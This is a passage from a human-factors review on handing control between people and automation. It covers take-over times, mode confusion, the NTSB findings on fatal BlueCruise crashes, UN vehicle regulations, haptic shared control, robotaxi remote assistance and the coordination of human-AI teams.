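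At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres a second, so it travels 233 metres in seven seconds and 333 metres in ten. With seven seconds' warning, a driver who first brakes after 3.1 seconds has travelled 103 of the 233 metres. Stopping in the remaining 130 requires a constant deceleration of about 4.3 m/s² (33.3² ÷ (2 × 130)), which is hard braking. With ten seconds' warning and the same delay, 2.4 m/s² would be enough, though drivers would probably react later if they had more time.

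A car travelling at 120 km/h can give ten seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle only if its sensors recognise the vehicle from 333 metres away. A bend or a lorry can make that impossible. The car can also gain time by slowing down, but only if it detects that it needs to.

### How long control takes to settle

Most take-over studies measure the time until the driver first deliberately brakes or steers. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for a full minute after the automation switched off and found that this first action indicates little about how well the person is driving.

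In a simulator study, 37 experienced drivers travelled on a 70 mph road. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds or more. In both drives, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to stabilise their position in the lane, which at 70 mph is more than a kilometre of road.

After the first ten seconds or so, steering and attention to the road were both steadier in the drive with the regular schedule. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers resume control better when they expect to. That is plausible, but the second system gave control only to drivers who had just been looking away, so their worse performance may reflect distraction as much as surprise. About half the drivers also learned to keep the automation on by facing the road, so the system changed their behavior during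 the experiment.

A regular schedule is impractical in a real car because drivers wouldn't want automation that switches off every six minutes. A long warning before a planned hand-off may have some of the same benefits. In a simulator experiment with 16 people, 50 seconds' notice led to better speed control and a better understanding of the situation over the next minute than five seconds' notice did.

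Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control when nothing is urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested non-emergency take-overs with 26 drivers aged 20 to 52, who travelled at a simulated 70 mph with and without a distracting task (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to *The Engineer*. At 70 mph, a car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest take-over.

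Some of that time was surely voluntary, because a driver with no reason to hurry may finish reading a sentence first. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median unhurried take-over lasts 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than one under time pressure. They also warn against designing for the average driver, because some drivers take much longer. A warning just long enough for the median driver is too short for half of drivers.

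*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of take-over times, combining 129 studies. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the signal included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes.

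The effect of practice suggests that drivers handle take-overs better in laboratory studies than they would on the road. A participant who takes over several times in an afternoon knows what the tone means, whereas a car's owner may hear it for the first time after months of uneventful commuting. The average take-over time also measures only the driver's first response, so designers can't use it to predict when the driver will be steering steadily again.

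### Mistaking one level for another

Take-over experiments usually begin with a clear signal, but drivers can also miss a change in what they are supposed to be doing.

One proposal for making hand-offs easier was to let a Level 3 car step down to partial automation, so that the driver would only have to start supervising. *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, tested this with 32 drivers and a comparison group of 16. Petermann and Schlag (2010) had studied similar transitions in a car where a hidden human driver simulated the automation. Both studies found more trouble with mode confusion than in a direct change between high automation and manual driving.

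This makes sense because a driver who misses a full hand-off soon notices the car drifting with nobody steering. After a step down to partial automation, the car keeps steering, so a driver who missed the change gets no such cue until the car meets something it can't handle.

Specialists also experience mode confusion. *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017) records the six months that Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, spent driving a Tesla Model S. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and greater susceptibility to distraction. One driver's diary can't show how common these problems are, but lack of expertise is a poor explanation for hers.

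Lane-keeping can also fail in a less noticeable way. Lane-centring systems rely on detecting lane markings, and many stop steering when they lose them. If the adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead) stays on, the car still feels automated. A changed icon may be the driver's only sign that the system has stopped steering, which makes this a silent autonomy shift. In 2020, the American Automobile Association drove several cars with such systems for 4,000 miles and found a problem about every eight miles, usually with keeping to the lane. The systems often disengaged with little notice.

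Automation can also surprise a driver without changing mode. PBS reports that many Tesla drivers complained to regulators that their cars gave no warning of unexpected behaviour when Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, was in use. The complaints concerned traffic violations such as running red lights. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had received 62 complaints when it asked Tesla for information. It is examining whether the car's indications are accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to intervene.

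Keeping drivers' eyes on the road doesn't fully solve this. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track and then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, even though the experimenters had explained the system's limits. These drivers knew the automation was on, but seem to have expected it to deal with the obstacle.

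### What the name suggests

Product names may encourage such expectations. In a 2019 survey for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, Eric Teoh asked members of the public about five Level 2 systems, giving their names but not their makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. The survey therefore measures what a name suggests to someone who has never used the system.

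Owners' beliefs also vary between brands. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites an IIHS study of owners of three manufacturers' cars. The share who were comfortable treating a Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free system. Autopilot's share was lower than Super Cruise's, so a system's name is only part of the explanation. Being allowed to let go of the wheel may affect owners' beliefs more than the name does.

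Experience can make drivers less careful. The NTSB also cites a 2025 study of everyday driving in cars that required hands on the wheel. Drivers triggered a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. They had presumably learned that they could let go until the warning came.

### Two fatal BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a hands-free Level 2 system. Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with it by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The version in the two crashes had two modes, shown by different icons.

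| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Motorways that Ford has approved and mapped | Most roads with clear lane markings |
| What the car checks | The driver's gaze | The driver's gaze and force on the wheel |
| Maximum speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

When a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode. Pilots of the 1980s would have recognised this, since an action meant to change the speed also changes the mode. But as far as the evidence shows, this kind of mode confusion did not cause either crash.

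On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert. Each time, it detected the driver's hands within two seconds, so the driver had responded to both mode changes.

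The driver was not watching the road. The car gave distraction warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Its monitoring camera triggered a warning only after the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. The NTSB gives the total time looking ahead as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The monitoring system classified the driver as attentive throughout. A driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds.

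On 3 March 2024, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal standard for presuming impairment. The driver was probably also holding a phone in front of the windscreen. The camera could not distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road, and it rated this driver as attentive too.

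The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on drivers who failed to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation, and it cited alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. The crashes are strong evidence that a driver can satisfy a monitoring camera without watching the road. They provide very little evidence about how people cope with a hand-off, because neither car attempted one. In Philadelphia, the last recorded mode change came 86 seconds before the impact, and the car never displayed a warning to resume control.

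A car can issue a take-over request only if it detects that the driver needs to take over, and neither Ford detected this in time. In Philadelphia the sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence score. Take-over research measures drivers' responses from the moment of the request, so it doesn't show how long a driver needs when there is no request.

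Even with perfect sensors, the car would have had trouble giving the driver seven seconds' warning there. The road curved over a crest, and the stopped cars came into view at least 524 feet (160 metres) ahead, which was about five seconds away at the Ford's speed and nearly eight at the speed limit. Another car, which swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash, may have shortened the view further.

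The investigation also found that, above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous on a motorway. The owner's manual did not mention this rule, and few owners could have guessed it. The same car may therefore brake for a stopped vehicle at 60 mph but not at 70, which counts as a change of mode under Bredereke and Lankenau's strict definition. The NTSB did not attribute either crash to a false belief about the rule.

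The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, which is more certain than its evidence allows. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown a good understanding of BlueCruise. But investigators never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and could not establish how much experience that person had. The driver told police that the car was in "auto drive". Alcohol and a phone are enough to explain the lack of response, but the driver may have misunderstood what the car would do.

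### Ford's reply

In a statement quoted by Noble in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Ford said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford called alcohol a key factor and promised to seriously consider the recommendations. It also said that how its automatic emergency braking and speed-limit system worked was not a factor in either crash.

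The NTSB's findings support only part of this defence. The equipment did work as Ford designed it, but the NTSB listed the design or performance of the automation as a contributing cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, the automation, including emergency braking, failed to detect the Honda. In Philadelphia, Ford had chosen not to tie BlueCruise to the speed-limit system. The drunk driver in San Antonio was the one in the stationary Honda, and police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. Aircraft designers offered a similar defence when they said that an autopilot had "performed as designed".

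The NTSB asked Ford to make the camera system add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warn the driver sooner. It also wants emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is active. Ford told Noble that version 1.4 and later already require this. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying the crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise.

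Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reports that Homendy also said hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety. Two crashes can't establish that they don't improve safety. Comparing a billion miles with the number of reported deaths wouldn't settle it either, because the reports are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' web forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

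### Two Teslas that stopped

In two fatal crashes in October 2025, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla that had driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a Model 3 that stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on 6 October. A lorry hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. The police could not explain why the car had stopped. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes the second crash, in Mesa, Arizona, on 31 October, in which a pickup truck hit a stationary Model 3 and killed its driver.

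Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The Florida match looks sound because the place, model, month and time all agree. Both filings list driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions and software versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. TechRadar and Gizmodo also covered the crashes, but they relied on Electrek's work, so they don't confirm it independently.

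The filings do not establish why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a fault that Tesla owners have often reported. The driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. Or the system may have alerted the driver, detected no response and stopped as designed, in which case the fallback for a failed hand-off created the danger. These cases deserve investigation, but they are not yet evidence of mode confusion or of a bad take-over request.

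### What the UN rules require

Two United Nations regulations set requirements for transitions in many countries, though not in the United States. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance (Level 2) systems. Because the driver is responsible throughout, the regulation does not guarantee time to take over. The car must make its status clear, monitor whether the driver is engaged, and issue increasingly insistent warnings if not. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. The regulation also covers how manufacturers describe these systems to customers, which addresses misleading names.

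The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation in April 2026. According to The Next Web, the system disengages and returns control if the driver ignores its warnings, then makes a controlled stop if the driver still does nothing. The weakness of this sequence is that it returns control to a driver who has just shown they aren't paying attention. The authority kept its safety assessment confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how it weighed this problem or the risk of stopping in moving traffic.

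UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised its maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The car must issue its take-over request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, early enough for a safe transition. If the car can foresee the event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand while it still has time to stop beforehand if nobody takes over. It must issue the demand for an unexpected event as soon as it detects it.

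The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Unless it has a severe fault, it must wait at least ten seconds after the take-over request starts before it begins this stop. At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, and the road ahead may not stay clear for that long, so it must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

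Ten seconds is longer than most drivers in the experiments needed for a first response, but shorter than the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took. Under the regulation, if a driver responds to the demand just by taking hold of the wheel, the automation may switch off only after the car confirms that the driver is attentive. This is close to the pilots' spoken exchange, in which one pilot keeps flying until the other has accepted control. But the car's part ends once the automation switches off, and the drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator then took more than half a minute to steer steadily.

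## Sharing control continuously, or removing the hand-off

The remedies described so far are meant to give people more warning or more time, but control still passes between person and machine in a single step. Two other proposals remove that step. In one, the person and the machine steer together throughout, so control can shift gradually. In the other, the vehicle handles its own failures by stopping safely, and people only advise it remotely.

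### The horse and its rider

The idea of steering together owes a lot to a comparison with riding a horse. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) describes a cyclist hurrying through a crowded park who can't steer and read a map at once, and so keeps stopping. A rider could read the map on the move because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. The rider would still feel through the reins and the saddle what the horse was doing.

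A rider can let a horse mostly choose the path by holding the reins loosely, or direct it closely by tightening them. A car or aircraft could work the same way if motors in the wheel or stick let the operator feel what the automation was doing. The operator would take more direct control by gripping more firmly. A vehicle that received no direction should try to reach a safe state, such as a full stop.

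Flemisch and colleagues left open whether tight and loose rein would be two distinct modes or the ends of a continuum. This matters for mode confusion because a person can miss a switch between two modes. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes a later flight-simulator version that had two distinct modes. If the pilot kept up a firm input on loose rein, the system changed to tight rein. A pilot holding the stick firmly for some other reason could presumably change the mode by accident.

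### How a shared wheel works

Haptic (touch-based) shared control is the engineering version of this idea. The person and the automation both apply force to the same wheel, stick or pedal, and its position still directly commands the vehicle. In one design, the automation calculates the best steering angle and a motor acts as a virtual spring, pulling the steering wheel towards that angle with more force the further away the wheel is.

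The stiffness of the spring sets how much authority the automation has. At zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and at high enough stiffness the driver can't overpower the motor. The driver's arms also act as a spring, and the driver can vary their stiffness by relaxing to let the wheel move or tensing to hold it still.

If nothing else acts on the wheel, it settles where the two springs balance:

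wheel angle = (1 − a) × driver's angle + a × automation's angle

Here *a* is the automation's share of the total stiffness. Suppose the automation's target is 10 degrees left, to follow a bend, while the driver aims for 2 degrees left. The driver holds the wheel with constant stiffness while the automation's stiffness gradually falls to zero.

| Time | Automation's stiffness compared with the driver's | a | Wheel angle |
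|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Three times | 0.75 | 8° left |
| 1 s | Equal | 0.50 | 6° left |
| 2 s | One third | 0.25 | 4° left |
| 3 s | None | 0 | 2° left |

If the automation had switched off at the start, the driver's own effort would have swung the wheel 6 degrees at once. Here the wheel moves 2 degrees a second, which gives the driver time to feel what is happening and change course. *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) proposed using haptic shared control in this way for take-overs, to replace the abrupt return to manual driving. The operator can also set the pace. *Haptic guidance on demand* (Smisek, Mugge and colleagues) tested eight people on a system in which grip force adjusted the automation's authority.

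A weighted sum works well when the two targets are close together but can be disastrous when they are far apart. If the driver steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the automation steers 20 degrees right with equal stiffness, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle. *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) discusses the similar case of a fork in the road and proposes "arbitration", a fast negotiation through the controls, with separate software making the decision if time runs out.

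Another solution leaves the choice of direction to the driver. Abbink and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which the wheel became less stiff around the angle that led into an obstacle, making it easier to turn either way. Once the driver had picked a side, the system helped with the turn. Drivers crashed less often and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than they did without support.

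### When the wheel feels the same either way

Blending human and computer commands can hide who is steering. The clearest case is what Abbink and colleagues call mixed-input shared control, in which a computer adds its own commands after the pilot has moved the stick, so the stick's position no longer shows what the aircraft has been told to do. The researchers, who favour haptic shared control, warn that pilots would find it hard to know when to disagree with such a system and might also lose their sense of how the aircraft handles without it.

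A haptic wheel avoids part of this problem because its position is the actual command. But the driver feels the automation only when the two disagree. In the example above, if both were aiming for 10 degrees, the spring would exert no force, as if the system were off. Joost de Winter points out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) that the forces can be too small to notice when a driver follows the target path closely or holds the wheel lightly. Volvo's Pilot Assist therefore needs status lights, so the driver again has to check an icon.

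### What happened when the support failed

In routine driving, shared control gives modest benefits. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with haptic steering and 8.7 without it. Abbink and colleagues report a larger effect in a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie, where lane-following improved by at least 30%. But when Griffiths and Gillespie put obstacles on the path the system was following, drivers hit more of them with haptic guidance than without it.

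A sudden failure is the more important test. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008), ten people drove a simulated car along a winding road with a motorised sidestick. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. Five drivers were using loose rein, which did most of the steering but needed a little extra force from them in curves. All five stayed on the road, though some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. The other five were using full automation, which let them release the stick, and all five left the road.

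If the type of automation made no difference, the chance that all five departures among the ten drivers would fall in the fully automated group is 1 in 252. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, although Flemisch and colleagues called it preliminary. The cause is less clear. The loose-rein drivers already had a hand on the stick, so the experiment may mainly show the value of holding the controls.

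Keeping people involved also limits their freedom to do other things, and that freedom is one of the main reasons for buying an automated car. In the same experiment, drivers completed an average of 35.2 visual search tasks under full automation and only 6.6 when driving by hand.

### The Michigan experiments

The University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019) describes a project on shared steering in routine and off-nominal conditions. It gives no results. In 2020, Michigan researchers published two relevant experiments, which may or may not have been part of the project.

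Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles on each run. Two were invisible to the driver and two others to the automation, so either alone would hit 20% of the obstacles, while a perfect team would hit none.

The experiment compared haptic shared control with two kinds of traded control. In one, the driver switched the automation on and off with a button. In the other, the automation took over the steering when it predicted a collision. Teams hit 1.8% of obstacles with shared control, 3% with the button and 6.7% with automatic intervention. The differences were not statistically significant, so the collision data do not fully support the paper's conclusion that shared control led to the best team performance. The clearest result was that teams using automatic intervention hit 28.8% of the obstacles that only the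 automation could detect, possibly because drivers resisted a swerve that seemed to have no reason.

Combining two competent drivers also introduced a few new errors. Teams hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both parties could detect, although neither had hit any of these when working alone. The participants knew how many faults to expect on each run, which real drivers do not.

The second experiment, reported in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), tested three groups of drivers, 48 people in total, in emergencies. As they drove at 60 km/h, a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the road about one second ahead, and the automation steered around it. One group's steering wheel was disconnected from the car during the manoeuvre. The other two groups could still influence the steering, one against a strong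 motor and the other against a weak one. After eight successful interventions, each driver experienced one failure.

| Collisions | Driver disconnected | Strong automation | Weak automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steers correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation ignores an obstacle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerves into oncoming traffic for no reason | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

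Drivers with the weak motor often spoiled a correct manoeuvre, but they could also override a wrong one. Drivers with the strong motor said they recognised the false swerve but could not overpower the motor in time. The differences in the middle row could be due to chance. The experimenters had told all the drivers that the automation would always help, which may have made them rely on it more.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a motor whose strength rises and falls with the automation's confidence. This would help with faults that lower that confidence. It would make things worse if the automation were wrong but highly confident, because the driver would face the strongest resistance when they most needed to override it.

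### Abbink against de Winter

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink based their 2022 paper on a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control in cars, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions.

Abbink argues that the familiar problems of automation, including lost mode awareness, fading skills and overreliance, come from the decision to trade control rather than from automation itself. Traded control works in airliners, in Abbink's view, because crews have training, procedures and time that most drivers lack. As long as drivers must catch the automation's mistakes, they should keep their hands on the wheel, where they can feel the automation's limits before it fails. The same software can support shared or traded control, so a manufacturer would not have to give up its technology.

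De Winter replies that people are slow and unreliable, and that keeping them in the loop lets their errors affect the driving. A machine alone holds a lane or a following distance more precisely. In one simulator study of shared control, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with haptic steering and 105.7 km/h without it, which offset some of the safety benefit. A driver who wants to change lanes also has to push against a system that steers to keep the car in its lane. Research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance can hamper the practice of skills.

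The evidence on skills is thin on both sides. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had yet proved that shared control preserves skills or awareness. De Winter's evidence comes from people learning new movements, while most drivers already know how to steer.

De Winter's strongest argument uses the emergency steering experiment. If the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and swerved into traffic in the other 1%, 1,000 emergencies would lead to about 10 collisions with the driver disconnected, 55 with strong shared control and 228 with weak shared control. Abbink would leave such systems out of the debate because they act only when a person no longer could. De Winter says this protects a claim by excluding the counterexample.

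The arithmetic is right, but it counts false swerves as a share of emergencies. In the experiment, the false swerve happened with no obstacle present, so a real system could make this mistake at any moment during ordinary driving. On the experiment's figures, disconnecting the driver is no longer the safest option once there are about 36 false swerves for every 100 real emergencies. Most drivers rarely face an emergency that calls for a violent swerve, so even a system that seldom swerves falsely could reach that ratio. De Winter's conclusion therefore depends on a false-alarm rate that the experiment did not measure.

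Petermeijer thinks both sides have chosen their evidence selectively. In a test-track study, Petermeijer and others compared traded and shared control using the same automation, which steered very close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With shared control, they had to push against the wheel to correct its path. Drivers preferred shared control, though both arrangements could become annoying. Petermeijer also warns that a driver might keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

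Petermeijer argues that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complicated the surroundings are. On a simple road, the automation can predict its limits early and give a long warning, which favours traded control. Where the amount of warning is unpredictable, as in a town, the driver should stay physically involved. In the most complicated traffic, even shared control would have to disengage, so some hand-offs would remain.

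This rule seems sensible in general, although the curves Petermeijer draws to illustrate it are hypothetical. It is harder to apply to a particular road. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on motorways, which count as simple surroundings, and neither car issued a takeover request.

The two opponents also disagree less than they seem to. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once manufacturers are prepared to take responsibility while the automation is active. They mainly disagree about cars whose drivers are still responsible. For those cars, the industry has often done what Abbink opposes, as with hands-free Level 2 systems.

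### Skipping conditional automation

Shared control still needs someone who is awake and holding the wheel. A car at SAE Level 4 (high automation) doesn't need this within the area and conditions it is designed for. If something goes wrong there, the car must bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping, without relying on a person to take over.

Some developers decided to remove the hand-off by skipping Level 3. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let employees try a motorway system in the early 2010s. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that they had been filmed napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company stopped developing features that depended on a driver taking over. Ford also planned to skip Level 3, and in 2016 it promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021.

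There is a good engineering argument for removing the hand-off. A Level 3 car has to keep driving safely until the driver is ready to take over, and some drivers take more than 20 seconds even when nothing is wrong. A car that can drive safely for that long, in whatever situation prompted the takeover request, is already close to being able to stop by itself. If it can stop reliably, the driver adds little safety in an emergency.

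The drawback of removing the hand-off is that the developer can no longer leave difficult cases to a driver. Ford's promised car never went on sale. Mercedes-Benz kept the hand-off and received approval for a Level 3 system in 2021. De Winter and colleagues report that it worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, so that it could give the driver ten seconds' notice. Level 3 limits where the car is useful, while Level 4 requires much more capable software.

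### The hand-offs that remain in robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities with nobody in the driving seat, but they still need human help. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera views and answers or suggests a route, while the car's software keeps driving. This is a role transition because a person joins the decision, but it isn't a take-over, and the car can wait if the worker is slow.

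Waiting is safe only if the car has stopped in a suitable place and its software has correctly identified why it stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about six metres. Pulling over is normally a cautious response to a collision, but here it caused further injury. No remote worker could have understood the scene quickly enough to prevent it.

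Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The power cut produced so many requests that answers were delayed.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 workers are enough if the requests are evenly spread. If a power cut leaves a third of the cars needing help in the same minute, the company needs 333 workers. The usual ratio of workers to cars is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a citywide emergency.

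A remote worker also starts without having watched the journey and, like someone taking over a ship from the shore, has to judge the situation through a data link. The worker has more time than a driver facing a take-over request, but may answer the car's request without knowing what information is missing from it. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights with fewer requests for confirmation. This reduces the load on remote workers, but it also removes a human check in the same conditions where the software's confidence had been low.

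## AI teammates whose roles change during a task

A hand-off in a car usually involves one or two functions, such as steering and speed control. Teammates divide a larger job and may swap several parts of it as they work. A person working with an AI teammate can therefore lose track of which parts are still theirs, as well as what the AI is doing. Long before AI could hold a conversation, researchers were asking what automation would need to do to be a good team member.

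### What people expect of a teammate

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people coordinate with each other and lists four requirements. People must agree to work together, usually without saying so. The paper calls this agreement a Basic Compact. They must be able to predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own (mutual predictability), and to redirect each other when priorities change (directability). They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's signals.

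Under the Basic Compact, anyone who intends to drop out of the joint work has to tell the others. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave predictably. By this standard, an AI teammate that changes its level of autonomy without telling the others breaks the agreement, even if its new behaviour is sensible.

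A shared display is not enough to establish common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large screen that everyone could see. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed it, so the commander called that person to check.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. For example, a machine should make its status and intentions obvious, negotiate goals, and warn people of trouble before it fails. Fixed alarm thresholds usually trigger such warnings too early or too late to be useful.

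Meeting one challenge can make another harder. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator's working style becomes less predictable, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to the machine. This poses a difficulty for adaptive automation, which is designed to change its behaviour.

Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They thought future agents might manage a limited version, as a young child or a novice does. Current AI agents can discuss goals far better than that comparison suggests, but they may still change what they are doing without mentioning it.

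### Delegating by plays

Agreeing in advance on what a machine may decide is one way to make it both predictable and directable. *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) bases its proposal on a sports team's playbook. A play is a template for reaching a particular goal. The person and the machine share a model that breaks the goal into tasks and subtasks, and the person can delegate at any level of that model. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions across tasks. They built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

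The operator of the hypothetical bridge drone might have a play called "inspect pier", made up of an approach, a scan and a return. The operator could leave all three to the AI pilot, or choose the approach path and delegate the rest. Either way, the operator would know before take-off which decisions the AI would make.

Delegation also helps settle what the machine should report. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, points out that automation can't save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. Their instructions indicate what they need to be told. If an operator asks a drone to scan from the north side, it should report if it can't fly there, but it need not describe every correction for the wind.

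According to the National Academies, plays reduced people's workload in several experiments, including some where conditions were unpredictable or no available play suited the situation well. People also found plays easy to understand. The National Academies' main concern is that someone who gives only broad instructions may know less about what is happening and be slower to see that they need to intervene. As of 2022, nobody had combined plays with AI based on deep learning. That gap matters because a play makes a machine predictable only if the machine follows the play.

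### Keeping track of who does what

In a team with fixed roles, people learn the division of labour once and can then rely on it. The National Academies observe that this changes when tasks can move between people and AI during the work. Who is doing what becomes part of the current situation, and every team member has to keep track of it.

The report calls the result shared situation awareness, meaning that team members have the same picture of the things they all need to know, but not necessarily of everything else. At the bridge, the operator and the colleague both knew about the people on the far bank, but the AI pilot, which was flying, did not have that information. The National Academies expect many such mismatches because people and AI systems gather information through different sensors and interpret it differently.

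A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, found that studies comparing whether the person or the system decides when roles change generally favoured leaving the choice to the person. People who made the choice had a lower workload, performed better and preferred making it themselves. But few studies had made the comparison, and the National Academies wanted more research on when transitions should happen, who should start them and how.

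Letting the system decide when to take over is easiest to justify when the person has no time to act. US Air Force fighters have a system that automatically takes the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, the system has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. It has one narrow purpose, which pilots understand. An AI teammate that takes over tasks because it estimates that a person is overloaded is harder to justify. The estimate may be wrong, and if it is right, the overloaded person also has to work out which tasks the AI has taken.

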